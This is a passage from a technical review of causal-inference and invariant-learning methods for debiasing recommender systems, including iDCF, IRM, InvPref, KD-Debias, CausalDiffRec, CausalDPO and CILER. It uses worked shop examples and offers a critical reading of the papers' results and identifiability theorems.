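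The same concerns come up in causal inference outside recommenders. *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding* (Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a network to sort recorded variables into proxy roles so that the analyst doesn't have to. *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) points out that methods that infer a latent variable, as iDCF does, remain biased if that variable doesn't match the real confounder. Jung instead looks for a summary of the proxies and other recorded variables that makes the treatment groups comparable, without trying to reconstruct the confounder.

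### Tests with a known confounder

In real data, nobody can check whether iDCF has found the right confounder, so Zhang and colleagues also simulated 2,000 users and 300 items. Each user has a two-number confounder, which stands for socio-economic status, and a proxy with five levels of consumption. The confounder affects both exposure and ratings, while the proxy has no direct effect on either. For the test, the researchers used each user's ratings of 15 randomly chosen items. These are the NDCG@5 scores as the confounder's effect on ratings increases:

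| | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.791 | 0.803 | 0.822 |
| Matrix factorisation with the proxy as an input | 0.791 | 0.803 | 0.822 |
| Deconfounder | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| iDCF without the proxy | 0.790 | 0.805 | 0.823 |
| iDCF | 0.797 | 0.817 | 0.837 |

The original deconfounder does no better than plain matrix factorisation at any level. Giving matrix factorisation the proxy doesn't help either, so iDCF's advantage comes from using the proxy to interpret the exposures, not simply from having more information. The paper says that iDCF performs best in every case, but at the weakest level its Recall@5 is 0.674, second to 0.676 for InvPref, a method that looks for preferences that stay the same across environments.

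The researchers then added random noise to the exposures and measured how well the inferred confounder correlated with the true one:

| Weight of the noise | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iDCF without the proxy | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| iDCF | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

With the noisiest exposures, the version without the proxy recovers almost none of the confounder, so most of iDCF's 0.61 probably comes from the proxy. The experiment did not test a version that infers the confounder from the proxy alone, which would have shown how much the exposures contribute. The proxy also helps when exposures are scarce. As each user saw fewer items, iDCF without the proxy became much less accurate, while the full method lost less accuracy.

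A much better estimate of the confounder improves recommendations only slightly. Without noise, the proxy raises the correlation from 0.61 to 0.84, but NDCG@5 rises by 0.007 to 0.014. One likely reason is that the user vector $e_u$ already captures much of the confounder's effect from the ratings. iDCF also had the highest scores on real responses to randomly shown items from Coat, Yahoo! R3 and KuaiRand.

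The simulation doesn't fully test the theorem because it violates the completeness condition. A proxy with five levels can't reflect every variation in two continuous numbers. iDCF can still do well because its rating formula is linear in the confounder, so it has only two confounder coefficients to learn for each item. Its success here depends on that formula being roughly right. The formula was roughly right for the simulated data, where the confounder's effect was linear until the final conversion to a five-point scale.

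## Learning preferences that hold across environments

iDCF needs a proxy to infer a hidden confounder. Invariant learning tries to manage without inferring it at all. If the confounder differs between periods or places, the misleading patterns it produces should differ too, while patterns that come from people's real preferences should stay the same. A recommender that keeps only the stable patterns would not need to know what the confounder was.

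### One cue that lasts and one that doesn't

Suppose the shop records customers' clicks in December and January, and customers click on half of the bags they see. The log contains two cues: whether a bag is in the customer's favourite colour, and whether it has a "trending" badge, which the shop puts on bags that already sell well. In March, the shop starts putting the badge on slow sellers instead.

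| Click rate | December | January | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags in the favourite colour | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Bags with the badge | 90% | 80% | 10% |

Bags without a cue have the opposite rates, so in December customers click on 25% of bags in other colours and 10% of bags without a badge. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the two cues are independent given whether the customer clicked.

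In the combined December and January data, badged bags have an 85% click rate, so an ordinary model trained on that data relies on the badge whenever badge and colour disagree. Its predictions are correct for 85% of the bags in those months, but only 10% in March. A model that uses colour alone is correct for 75% of the bags in every month.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, turns this idea into a training objective. The model has a representation $\Phi$, which picks out features, and a predictor $w$, which turns them into a click probability. IRM looks for

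$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the prediction error in environment $e$. Given the representation, a single predictor has to be the best possible one in every environment. The badge fails this condition, because the best prediction for a badged bag is 90% in December and 80% in January. Colour passes, because 75% is the best prediction in both.

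Enforcing the condition exactly is hard, so the practical version lets $\Phi$ output the score itself and adds a penalty:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The penalty measures how quickly the error would change if we scaled all the scores up or down slightly. For a badge rule fitted to both months, this slope is −0.09 in December, when its predictions are underconfident, and +0.09 in January, when they are overconfident. The colour rule's slope is zero in both months. But the badge rule has the lower prediction error, so with the usual logarithmic loss the colour rule only beats it if $\lambda$ is above about 19. A zero slope is a weaker requirement than the original condition, since it only rules out improvements from rescaling.

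IRM can fail even when a model meets the original condition exactly. With a single environment, the condition doesn't help, because the best predictor for that environment always passes. With two environments, a model can pass by combining two unstable cues. Suppose the shop also has a "staff pick" badge, and customers click on 80% of the bags that carry it in December and 90% in January, the reverse of the trending badge. Neither badge passes alone, but the number of badges does, because in both months customers click on 97% of bags with two badges, 50% of bags with one and 3% of bags with none. The count also predicts clicks better than colour does, so IRM will use it. If the shop then puts both badges on slow sellers, the click rate for bags with two badges drops to 1%.

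In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved a general version of this for linear models. IRM can select a mixture of unstable cues unless there are more environments than unstable cues. They also showed that with non-linear models, IRM can fail badly on data that differ enough from the training environments. The need for so many environments is a serious limitation for a shop, whose log may contain dozens of unstable cues, such as discounts, page positions and seasonal displays, but only a few clearly different periods.

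### InvPref: inferring the environments

IRM also needs labelled environments. A log sometimes contains usable labels, and *User Invariant Preference Learning for Multi-Behavior Recommendation* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) builds environments from types of behaviour, such as clicks and purchases. But often nobody recorded the conditions that distorted the log, so *Invariant Preference Learning for General Debiasing in Recommendation* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2022) infers the environments while training its model, InvPref.

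InvPref gives each user and each item an invariant vector and a variant vector, and gives each environment a vector $q_e$. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Debiasing Learning for Recommendation via Biased Imputation*, write the two kinds of preference as

$$m_{ui}=u^{\text{inv}}\odot i^{\text{inv}},\qquad n_{ui}=u^{\text{var}}\odot i^{\text{var}}\odot q_e.$$

Adding up the entries of $m_{ui}$ or $n_{ui}$ and applying the sigmoid function gives a click probability. The training objective is

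$$L_{\text{inv}}-\alpha L_{\text{env}}+\beta L_{\text{var}}.$$

$L_{\text{inv}}$ is the error of the invariant prediction alone, and $L_{\text{var}}$ is the error of the product of the invariant and variant predictions. $L_{\text{env}}$ is the error of a classifier that predicts a record's environment from $m_{ui}$. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce this error and the invariant vectors to increase it, much as CDCOR trains its encoder to hide which service a user's preferences came from.

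Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the environment labels fixed, and update the vectors and the classifier.
2. Keep the vectors fixed, and move each record to the environment that gives it the lowest $L_{\text{var}}$.

Suppose Ana bought a blue bag during the television craze. The invariant prediction is 0.3, because she prefers red, and the variant prediction is 0.9 in environment 1 and 0.4 in environment 2. The products are 0.27 and 0.12, with losses of 1.31 and 2.12, so InvPref assigns the record to environment 1, which has the lower loss. If it assigns other purchases from the craze there too, $q_1$ can come to represent the craze. InvPref uses only the invariant vectors for recommendations.

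The procedure doesn't guarantee that the inferred environments correspond to real causes of bias. In the badge example, if the shop loses the dates, it can still split the log in many ways. Take the records where colour correctly indicates the customer's choice, and put 60% of them in group A, along with 20% of the remaining records. Put everything else in group B. The groups are the same size, and the cues are correct this often:

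| | Colour | Trending badge |
|---|---|---|
| December | 75% | 90% |
| January | 75% | 80% |
| Group A | 90% | 85% |
| Group B | 60% | 85% |

Both splits come from the same records. With the months as environments, colour is stable and the badge isn't. With groups A and B it's the other way round, so an invariant method would keep the badge, which is the wrong cue. We can't tell from the log alone which split is right. InvPref's second step chooses a split by how well each environment's vector predicts the outcome, but a good fit is no evidence that the environment represents a source of bias.

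The classifier can also remove real preferences. Suppose many tourists who love red visit the shop in December. Each customer's taste is stable, but a liking for red now helps the classifier recognise December records, so training pushes it out of the invariant vectors. IRM's condition would keep it, because people who love red click on red bags at the same rate in both months. InvPref's requirement that the invariant vectors should not reveal the environment is therefore different from IRM's condition.

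Bai and colleagues trained InvPref 20 times on the Yahoo! R3 song ratings with different random starting points, and its accuracy varied noticeably from run to run. This would be expected if training can settle on several different splits, but they did not compare the environments the runs produced.

Later methods choose or constrain the split differently. *Unbiased Recommendation Through Invariant Representation Learning* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) partitions the log using a separate part of the network meant to capture misleading signals. CILER (Wang, Gong and colleagues) adds assumptions intended to make the stable part identifiable.

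CICDOR, Zhu and colleagues' method for searching written reviews for confounders, assumes that the links from users' attributes to their preferences stay the same when the data shift, and it does not infer environments. CDCOR learned one loop-free graph, for preferences shared by two services. CICDOR adds a second graph for preferences specific to the service with less data. To make a prediction, it sets the preference entries to zero and uses the graph to recompute them from the attributes, which removes anything the attributes don't explain. But these attributes are vectors learned from user identities, so the method relies on learned coordinates having stable causal links to preferences.

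CICDOR first uses a language model to find possible confounders mentioned in reviews. A conventional causal discovery algorithm then removes redundant ones by testing which variables are still related once others are held fixed. If the remaining variables don't explain users' choices well enough, CICDOR uses the language model to find more.

### KD-Debias: reusing the variant part

A user's real preferences can vary between environments. Ana may want a large bag for work on weekdays and a small one at weekends, and a model that keeps only what is constant would ignore both preferences. In the extreme case, a model could give every customer the same vector, which would be perfectly invariant but couldn't personalise anything. *Discriminative-Invariant Representation Learning for Unbiased Recommendation* shows formally that a recommender's accuracy depends both on invariance and on how well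 the representation separates what users like from what they don't. It also shows that existing invariant methods can damage this separation when data are sparse.

Bai and colleagues found that InvPref's variant predictions were sometimes closer to users' ratings of randomly chosen items than its invariant predictions were. This is weak evidence that the variant part is useful, since even a poor second predictor will be closer in some cases. A better test, which their method KD-Debias makes possible, is whether adding the variant part improves recommendations.

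KD-Debias first trains a model in the same way as InvPref. It then combines the invariant prediction $\hat y^{\text{inv}}$ and the variant prediction $\hat y^{\text{var}}$ for each recorded pair:

$$w=\big(1-|\hat y^{\text{inv}}-\hat y^{\text{var}}|\big)^{\gamma},\qquad \hat y^{*}=w\,\hat y^{\text{inv}}+(1-w)\,\hat y^{\text{var}}.$$

For Ana's blue bag, the predictions are 0.3 and 0.9. With $\gamma=0.17$, the value that Bai and colleagues use, $w$ is 0.86 and the combined prediction is 0.39. If the variant prediction were 0.5 instead of 0.9, its weight would fall from 0.14 to 0.04, and the combined prediction would be 0.31. A new matrix factorisation model, the student, then learns to reproduce the combined predictions. This is knowledge distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

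The variant part therefore gets more weight when the two predictions disagree more. Bai and colleagues reason that a large gap means the user's current needs differ from their long-term preferences. But a strong bias would also produce a large gap, and the formula doesn't distinguish a change in Ana's needs from a purchase she made only because of the craze.

They tested KD-Debias on songs from Yahoo! R3 and on Coat, a small set of coat ratings from 290 users, using items chosen at random in both cases:

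| NDCG@5 | Yahoo! R3 | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| InvPref | 0.658 | 0.424 |
| Student trained on invariant predictions only | 0.669 | 0.428 |
| Student trained on an equal mix | 0.660 | 0.464 |
| Combined predictions without a student | 0.633 | 0.429 |
| KD-Debias | 0.674 | 0.469 |

On Yahoo! R3, about 70% of the improvement over InvPref remains when the student never uses the variant part, so most of the gain there comes from training a second, simpler model. On Coat, the variant part accounts for over 90% of the improvement. The objection to discarding the variant part is therefore well supported on Coat but only slightly supported on Yahoo! R3.

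Bai and colleagues say KD-Debias needs no randomly exposed data for training, but they used 5% of those data to choose its settings, including $\gamma$. Accuracy rises and then falls as $\gamma$ increases, so a shop with no randomly exposed data would need another way to choose how much of the variant part to use.

### CausalDiffRec: editing the interaction graph

Another option is to create artificial environments by changing the log. CausalDiffRec does this for recommenders such as LightGCN, which work on a graph of past interactions. *Graph Representation Learning via Causal Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Zhao, Lan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example from the Covid-19 pandemic, when people bought both masks and exercise equipment. After the pandemic, a recommender that links the two may keep suggesting exercise equipment to people who buy masks.

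Their causal graph has an unrecorded environment $E$ that affects both the interaction graph $G$ and users' later choices $Y$. Recorded attributes $I$, such as an item's category, also affect $Y$. To remove the environment's effect on $G$, they aim for

$$P(Y\mid do(G))=\mathbb E_{e}\big[P(Y\mid G,e,I)\big],$$

which averages over environments in the same way that PD averages over levels of popularity. The difference is that a platform can count popularity but has no record of $E$, so CausalDiffRec has to infer it.

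The method has three parts:

- The *generator* makes $K$ copies of the graph and adds or removes some links in each. Reinforcement learning chooses the links, with the aim of making the model's error differ between copies.
- The *inference module* compresses each copy into vectors and estimates a hidden environment variable $z$. It uses a variational bound like COR's.
- The *diffusion module* gradually adds random noise to the vectors and learns to remove it again with $z$ as an extra input. Its loss is $\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x^t,z,t)\rVert^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the noise added, $x^t$ is the noisy vector after $t$ steps and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise.

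The full objective is

$$L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{generator}}+\lambda_2(L_{\text{VGAE}}+L_{\text{diffusion}})+\lambda_3L_{\text{envInf}}.$$

$L_{\text{rec}}$ trains the model to rank items with a recorded interaction above those without one. $L_{\text{generator}}$ is the variance of the error across the copies, $L_{\text{VGAE}}$ is the bound for the graph autoencoder used for compression, and $L_{\text{envInf}}$ is the bound for the environment variable.

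The printed formulas contain several errors. Training minimises the objective, but $L_{\text{VGAE}}$ and $L_{\text{envInf}}$ are lower bounds that it should maximise, so both need a minus sign. The formula for editing links also has a sign reversed, so it turns an existing link (1) into a 2 and a missing link (0) into a −1. Finally, the objective only reduces the variance, but the generator should increase it to make the copies different, while the recommender should reduce it. *Invariance Matters* (2025), which generates noisy versions of users' social networks, uses adversarial training to get diverse environments.

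Zhao and colleagues present two guarantees. Minimising the objective encourages representations that predict equally well in all environments and contain enough information to do so, and it also minimises an upper bound on the out-of-distribution error. However, they define that error as an average over the *training* environments, so the bound doesn't cover an environment unlike those in training. Edited copies of a pandemic log may not resemble shopping after the pandemic.

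They removed the generator and the inference module in turn. These are the Recall@20 scores on tests with shifts in time (Food), exposure (KuaiRec) and popularity (Yelp and Douban):

| | Food | KuaiRec | Yelp | Douban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.040 | 0.127 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| CausalDiffRec without the generator | 0.026 | 0.157 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| CausalDiffRec without environment inference | 0.014 | 0.174 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
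| CausalDiffRec | 0.041 | 0.163 | 0.012 | 0.020 |

On Yelp and Douban, removing either part cuts recall by at least half. On Food, the version without environment inference reaches about a third of LightGCN's recall, even though CausalDiffRec is built on LightGCN. Removing the module seems to break the model instead of turning it back into an ordinary recommender, so the comparison exaggerates what the module adds. Replacing $z$ with random numbers and retraining would be a fairer test.

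Some of the KuaiRec numbers are also doubtful. Without environment inference, recall is 0.174 for the top 20 items but 0.005 for the top 10, which would mean that nearly all the correct recommendations ranked 11th to 20th. The LightGCN score matches the score for a different model, DR-GNN, in the paper's main comparison.

### CausalDPO: an invariance penalty for language models

A language model can also serve as a recommender. It reads a description of what a user has chosen before and generates the name of the next item. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce users' recorded choices. They may then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of a chosen item $y_w$ and a rejected item $y_l$ for the same history $x$. DPO minimises the average of

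$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to generate the chosen item, and less likely to generate the rejected one, than the frozen copy is.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* that DPO made a model recommend popular items even more often and obscure ones less. They argue that if a feature of the environment is more common among chosen items than rejected ones, DPO keeps increasing the weight on it. The same argument applies to any feature that separates the two groups, including users' real tastes, so it doesn't show that DPO favours misleading features in particular.

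The choice of rejected items may explain part of the problem. The researchers draw them at random, which rewards popularity, as it did when DICE used randomly chosen unclicked films.

The CausalDPO method infers environments within each batch of training examples. It compresses the language model's internal representation of each example into a shorter vector, then uses DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, to find dense groups of these vectors. Each example belongs partly to every group, in proportion to $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is its distance from the group's centre. With two groups, an example at distances 1 and 2 from their centres belongs 73% to the nearer group and 27% to the other.

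The training objective is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(p_m,p_{m'}),$$

where $p_m$ is the distribution of the model's outputs for chosen items in group $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. For samples $z$ and $z'$ and a similarity function $k$, its square is the average of $k(z,z')$ within one distribution, plus the same average within the other, minus twice the average between them. It is zero if the distributions match.

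CausalDPO adds a penalty to DPO that makes outputs similar across groups, whereas IRM requires the same prediction rule to work best in each group. Zhao and colleagues motivate CausalDPO with an average over environments like CausalDiffRec's, but the objective doesn't include that average. If one group contains loyal fans of a single author and another contains people who read a bit of everything, a good model should be more confident about the fans, but the penalty discourages this difference in confidence.

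The theory has two parts here as well. One proposition states that as the MMD goes to zero, the model's outputs have the same distribution in every group, while the DPO term keeps chosen items ahead of rejected ones. The first half follows from the definition of the MMD, but the second requires a value of $\lambda$ at which the two aims don't conflict. The other proposition bounds the gap between the model's true error and its average error over $n$ training environments by

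$$c\,\mathrm{MMD}(p,q)+2R+B\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/n}.$$

$c$ limits how quickly the loss can change, $R$ measures how flexible the model is, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The first term compares the test environments $p$ with the training environments $q$. CausalDPO's penalty compares training groups with one another, so reducing the penalty may not reduce this term. The bound is also very loose when there are few environments. At 95% confidence with fewer than eight environments, the last term alone exceeds $B$.

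An ablation labelled as removing CausalDPO skips the whole preference-training stage, so it doesn't isolate the penalty. A more useful comparison adds the penalty to DPO and to three variants of it. These are the shares of tests, in per cent, in which the right item was in the top ten, on films with a shift in time and on books with a simulated shift in exposure:

| | Films, no penalty | Films, with penalty | Books, no penalty | Books, with penalty |
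|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| CPO | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| SimPO | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Dr.DPO | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

The penalty improves scores in all eight cases. But supervised fine-tuning alone scores 0.55 on films and 0.52 on books, better than any of the four methods without the penalty. Preference training without the penalty lowered scores in these tests, and much of the penalty's benefit comes from reversing that drop. CausalDPO gains 0.06 points on films and 0.12 on books over fine-tuning alone, but elsewhere the paper gives CausalDPO's film score as 0.58, which would halve the gain on films.

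The groups seem to reflect real differences in the data. They roughly follow item popularity on Yelp, where the test shifts popularity, and time period on the film data, where the test shifts time. However, the researchers did not test the penalty with randomly assigned groups, so part of its effect could come from generally limiting how far DPO changes the model.

Results on unshifted data are another reason to suspect this. A model that gives up an unstable cue should lose some accuracy while the cue still works, as the model that uses only colour does in December and January. Yet CausalDPO and CausalDiffRec both beat their competitors on unshifted data too. Zhao and colleagues attribute CausalDiffRec's lead there to the altered copies of the graph and the extra information about users and items, and neither requires the model to have found preferences that hold across environments.

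## Whether interaction data determine the hidden factors

Methods that separate stable preferences from changing ones usually learn the separation by fitting a log of past choices. COR, for example, does this and then, when a customer's circumstances change, keeps one part of her representation and replaces the other. This is reliable only if the log determines which part is stable, and in general it doesn't. A model with the wrong split can predict every recorded choice perfectly and still predict badly once a customer's circumstances change.

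### A rotation that only shows after Ana's raise

Suppose one model of the shop describes each customer by a taste for expensive goods, $a$, and a liking for red, $b$. A decoder turns these two numbers into a score for each bag. A second model stores

$$a'=0.8a-0.6b,\qquad b'=0.6a+0.8b,$$

which rotates every customer's vector by about 37 degrees. Its decoder first rotates the vector back, using $a=0.8a'+0.6b'$ and $b=-0.6a'+0.8b'$, and then scores the bags as before.

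| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Ana before her raise | (−1, 1) | (−1.4, 0.2) |
| Average low earner | (−1, 0) | (−0.8, −0.6) |
| Average high earner | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |

The two models give every customer the same score for every bag, so both fit the log equally well. When Ana gets her raise, the shop replaces the first number, which it treats as changeable, with the average for high earners. It keeps the second, which it treats as stable.

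In the first model, Ana's vector becomes (1, 1), and the expensive red bag scores highest, at 2. In the second, her vector becomes (0.8, 0.2), which the decoder converts back to (0.76, −0.32). The negative second value makes Ana appear to dislike red, so the expensive blue bag scores 1.08, the expensive red one scores 0.44, and the shop recommends the wrong bag.

Low and high earners have the same average $b$ but different average $b'$. A shop that knows its customers' incomes could therefore reject the second model if it assumes that stable preferences don't depend on income. COR's graph includes this assumption, but only for its stable part.

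Assuming a particular distribution for the hidden variables doesn't solve the problem. If they are independent standard normal numbers, as COR's unrecorded features are, then rotating them gives independent standard normal numbers again. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a much more general result. Take any two or more hidden variables with a density of the form

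$$p(z)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}p(z_i).$$

Infinitely many invertible functions $f$ give $f(z)$ the same distribution as $z$, even though every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$. If the variables aren't normal, we can construct such a function by converting each one to a normal variable, rotating, and converting back. A decoder that undoes $f$ and then applies the original decoder generates the same data from the mixed variables $f(z)$ as the original decoder does from $z$.

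The theorem rules out disentanglement from the data alone. A method might still succeed with suitable assumptions about the model and the data, which Locatello and colleagues call inductive biases. To test whether the biases in existing methods were enough, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors such as shape and position, using six methods, six penalty strengths per method and 50 random starting points.

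The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random starting point. Settings that scored best on one dataset and measure did at least as well as randomly chosen settings only 54.9% of the time when used on a different dataset with a different measure. The researchers found no reliable way to recognise a good run without the true factors, which a recommender never has. Higher scores also did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that different measures sometimes give conflicting results about which representations are disentangled.

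The recommender version of this problem is preference entanglement, from the CILER paper. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible relabelling of the hidden environment leaves the interactions unchanged if the mechanism that turns environments into preferences undoes the relabelling. The deconfounder has a separate problem, since even a unique hidden factor would not be enough to determine how that factor affects ratings.

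### When a training penalty picks the answer

Training sometimes settles on one of the equivalent versions, but for the wrong reason. In *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) studied the matrix factorisation behind Community Notes, the system X uses to choose which crowd-written fact-checks to display. In the model's simplest form, a rating equals the note's quality plus the reviewer's political position times the note's political leaning. Their example has three reviewers, with political positions of −0.5 (left), 0 and 2 (right), and two notes, with leanings of −1 and 1.

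| | Ratings by the three reviewers | Quality, original version | Quality, shifted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A, left-leaning | 1.3, 0.8, −1.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Note B, right-leaning | 0.1, 0.6, 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The shifted version moves every reviewer one unit to the left and adjusts the quality scores to compensate. Note B now has a higher quality score than note A, but all six ratings stay the same, so the ratings don't determine which reviewer is neutral.

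The length penalty doesn't distinguish between Ana's two sets of coordinates, but it does determine the neutral point here. Gamba and colleagues prove that, if quality and leaning are uncorrelated and both average zero, the penalty puts the estimated neutral point between the true one and the average reviewer. If most reviewers lean right, right-leaning notes get quality scores that are too high. Correcting this requires information from outside the ratings, such as expert judgements or whether a note cites its sources.

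### How CILER restricts the model

CILER stands for Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Recommendation. It uses recorded user features as its outside information. Let $x$ be those features, $\varepsilon$ the hidden environment, $s$ the stable preferences and $v$ the preferences that respond to the environment. CILER adds two restrictions:

$$p(\varepsilon\mid x)\propto b(\varepsilon)\exp\!\big(\eta(x)^{\top}T(\varepsilon)\big),\qquad v_i=g_i\big(\text{parents of }v_i;\Lambda_i(x)\big)+\varepsilon_i.$$

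The first is that the environment's distribution belongs to an exponential family, which includes the normal, gamma and beta distributions. The function $b$ is fixed, $T$ contains the quantities that describe the distribution's shape, and a network $\eta$ computes their weights from the user's features. For a normal distribution, $T$ contains $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^2$, so the weights computed from a customer's income determine the mean and spread of each environment variable.

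The second restriction makes each changeable preference a polynomial in other changeable preferences, plus its own environment variable. CILER uses degree-two polynomials whose coefficients $\Lambda_i$ depend on the same features as the environment does.

To see why varying coefficients help, suppose every user's taste for famous brands is half their taste for expensive goods plus a remainder. A second model could store only the remainder and have its decoder add back half the taste for expensive goods. But if the coefficient is 0 for low earners and 0.6 for high earners, no single decoder can add the right amount for both groups.

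This idea comes from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiable Latent Polynomial Causal Models Through the Lens of Change*. They tested it by simulating a chain of four hidden variables and keeping one coefficient fixed at a time. Their method failed to recover the variable at the end of the arrow with the fixed coefficient, as their theory predicts.

CILER trains on a bound like COR's, with extra terms that fit the preferences to the polynomials and limit the number of arrows. To make a recommendation, it draws several environments from the distribution for Ana's features and averages each item's probability across them. A second result shows that, if the rest of the model is correct, the extra logarithmic loss from using the wrong environment distribution is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the inferred one.

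### Testing the theorem's conditions

Under three conditions, the main theorem guarantees that two CILER models with the same distribution of interactions also have the same changeable preferences and the same arrows between them. The models can differ only in the order of the preferences and in an invertible rescaling of each one. A fourth condition extends the result to new data.

**The features must vary enough.** If there are $k$ environment variables, each described by $m$ quantities, the log must contain at least $mk+1$ feature values that change their distribution in independent ways. For normal variables $m$ is 2, so even one environment variable needs three values, and a shop that records only "low" and "high" income has too few. On Meituan, CILER did best with about seven environment variables, which would need 15 values.

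CILER also requires the coefficients to vary, but its condition is weaker than the original theorem's. Liu and colleagues require every coefficient to change and to equal zero when the features are zero. CILER omits the zero condition, and without it the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the coefficient linking a taste for expensive goods to a taste for famous brands is 0.2 for low earners and 0.8 for high earners. A second model can subtract 0.2 times the first taste from the second and have the decoder add it back. Its coefficients are 0 and 0.6, which vary just as much, but its second factor is a mixture of the two tastes. Ruling this out requires knowing at what income the first taste stops affecting the second, and a shop has no obvious way to find that out.

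The ordering of the preferences is easier to justify than the family of distributions or the degree of the polynomial. The theorem allows the preferences to be recovered in any order, so any graph without loops can be arranged to fit. Wang and colleagues choose the family by its accuracy on validation data, which can't confirm that the family is correct. The Dirichlet distribution, one of the candidates, was among the best performers on the synthetic data even though it makes the environment variables depend on one another, which the theorem forbids.

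The theorem assumes an **injective decoder**, meaning that different preferences must lead to different item scores. This is plausible with thousands of items and a few dozen hidden numbers. But the data contain purchases rather than scores, so the theorem also assumes that the distribution of purchases determines the distribution of scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extra assumption.

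Hidden factors are hard to determine from interaction data when customers buy little. Suppose each customer buys one bag, and half the bags sold are red. Everyone might choose red half the time, or half the customers might always choose red and the rest never do. A second purchase from each customer would help to separate these cases, since half the customers would buy one red bag and one of another colour in the first case, and none would in the second. In general, $n$ purchases per customer determine only the first $n$ moments of the distribution of choice probabilities. Meituan's unshifted data contain about five interactions per user.

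The features seen after deployment must also occur in training, and there must be a fixed limit on how many times more common any of them can become. COR's synthetic data, which CILER also uses, break the second requirement. Because the mean income moves from −1 to +1, an income of $x$ becomes $e^{2x}$ times as common, a ratio with no upper limit. With 1,000 training users, we would expect roughly a tenth of the new incomes to be higher than any in the training data.

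The theorem has a further gap concerning the split between stable and changeable preferences. CILER lets the stable preferences depend on the user's features too, through a network with no polynomial restriction. Suppose income affects both the taste for expensive goods and the taste for famous brands, and each taste is normally distributed with a mean and spread that vary enough with income. The first taste can be changeable and the second stable in one model, and the reverse in another. Both models fit the same log and meet the listed conditions, so the log and those conditions don't determine which taste is stable. The proof applies Liu and colleagues' theorem to the changeable preferences without a restriction on the stable ones that would prevent this swap.

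### Recovering known variables

Wang and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the hidden variables and could break one condition at a time. These are averages over ten runs:

| Condition broken | Measure | Condition met | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features shuffled between users | Error in the environment's mean | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Same features for everyone | Error in the environment's mean | 0.27 | 1.08 |
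| Too few independent changes | Correlation with the true variables | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Too few independent changes | Share of variance explained | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Linear mechanism | Error in the mechanism | 0.53 | 3.12 |
| No links between preferences | Error in the mechanism | 0.53 | 4.83 |

Every result goes in the direction the theory predicts, but the theorem assumes unlimited data. In practice, even with enough variation in the features, the learned variables explained less than half of the variance in the true ones. Without enough variation, the correlation was only 0.09 lower, so most of the shortfall must have other causes, such as limited data or imperfect training.

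The researchers also compared the correct family of distributions with a normal distribution. The correct family fitted better for gamma and beta variables, but also for two families that the theorem doesn't cover. This shows that choosing the wrong distribution worsens the fit, which would be true whether or not the hidden variables were identifiable.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues simulated two to seven hidden variables under 30 environments. CILER's variables correlated more strongly with the true ones than those of three other autoencoders, including the iVAE that iDCF uses. All the methods got worse as the number of variables grew. Wang and colleagues note that more variables require more variation across environments. However, seven variables with two-parameter noise need only 15 suitable environments, so a shortage of environments probably doesn't fully explain the decline.

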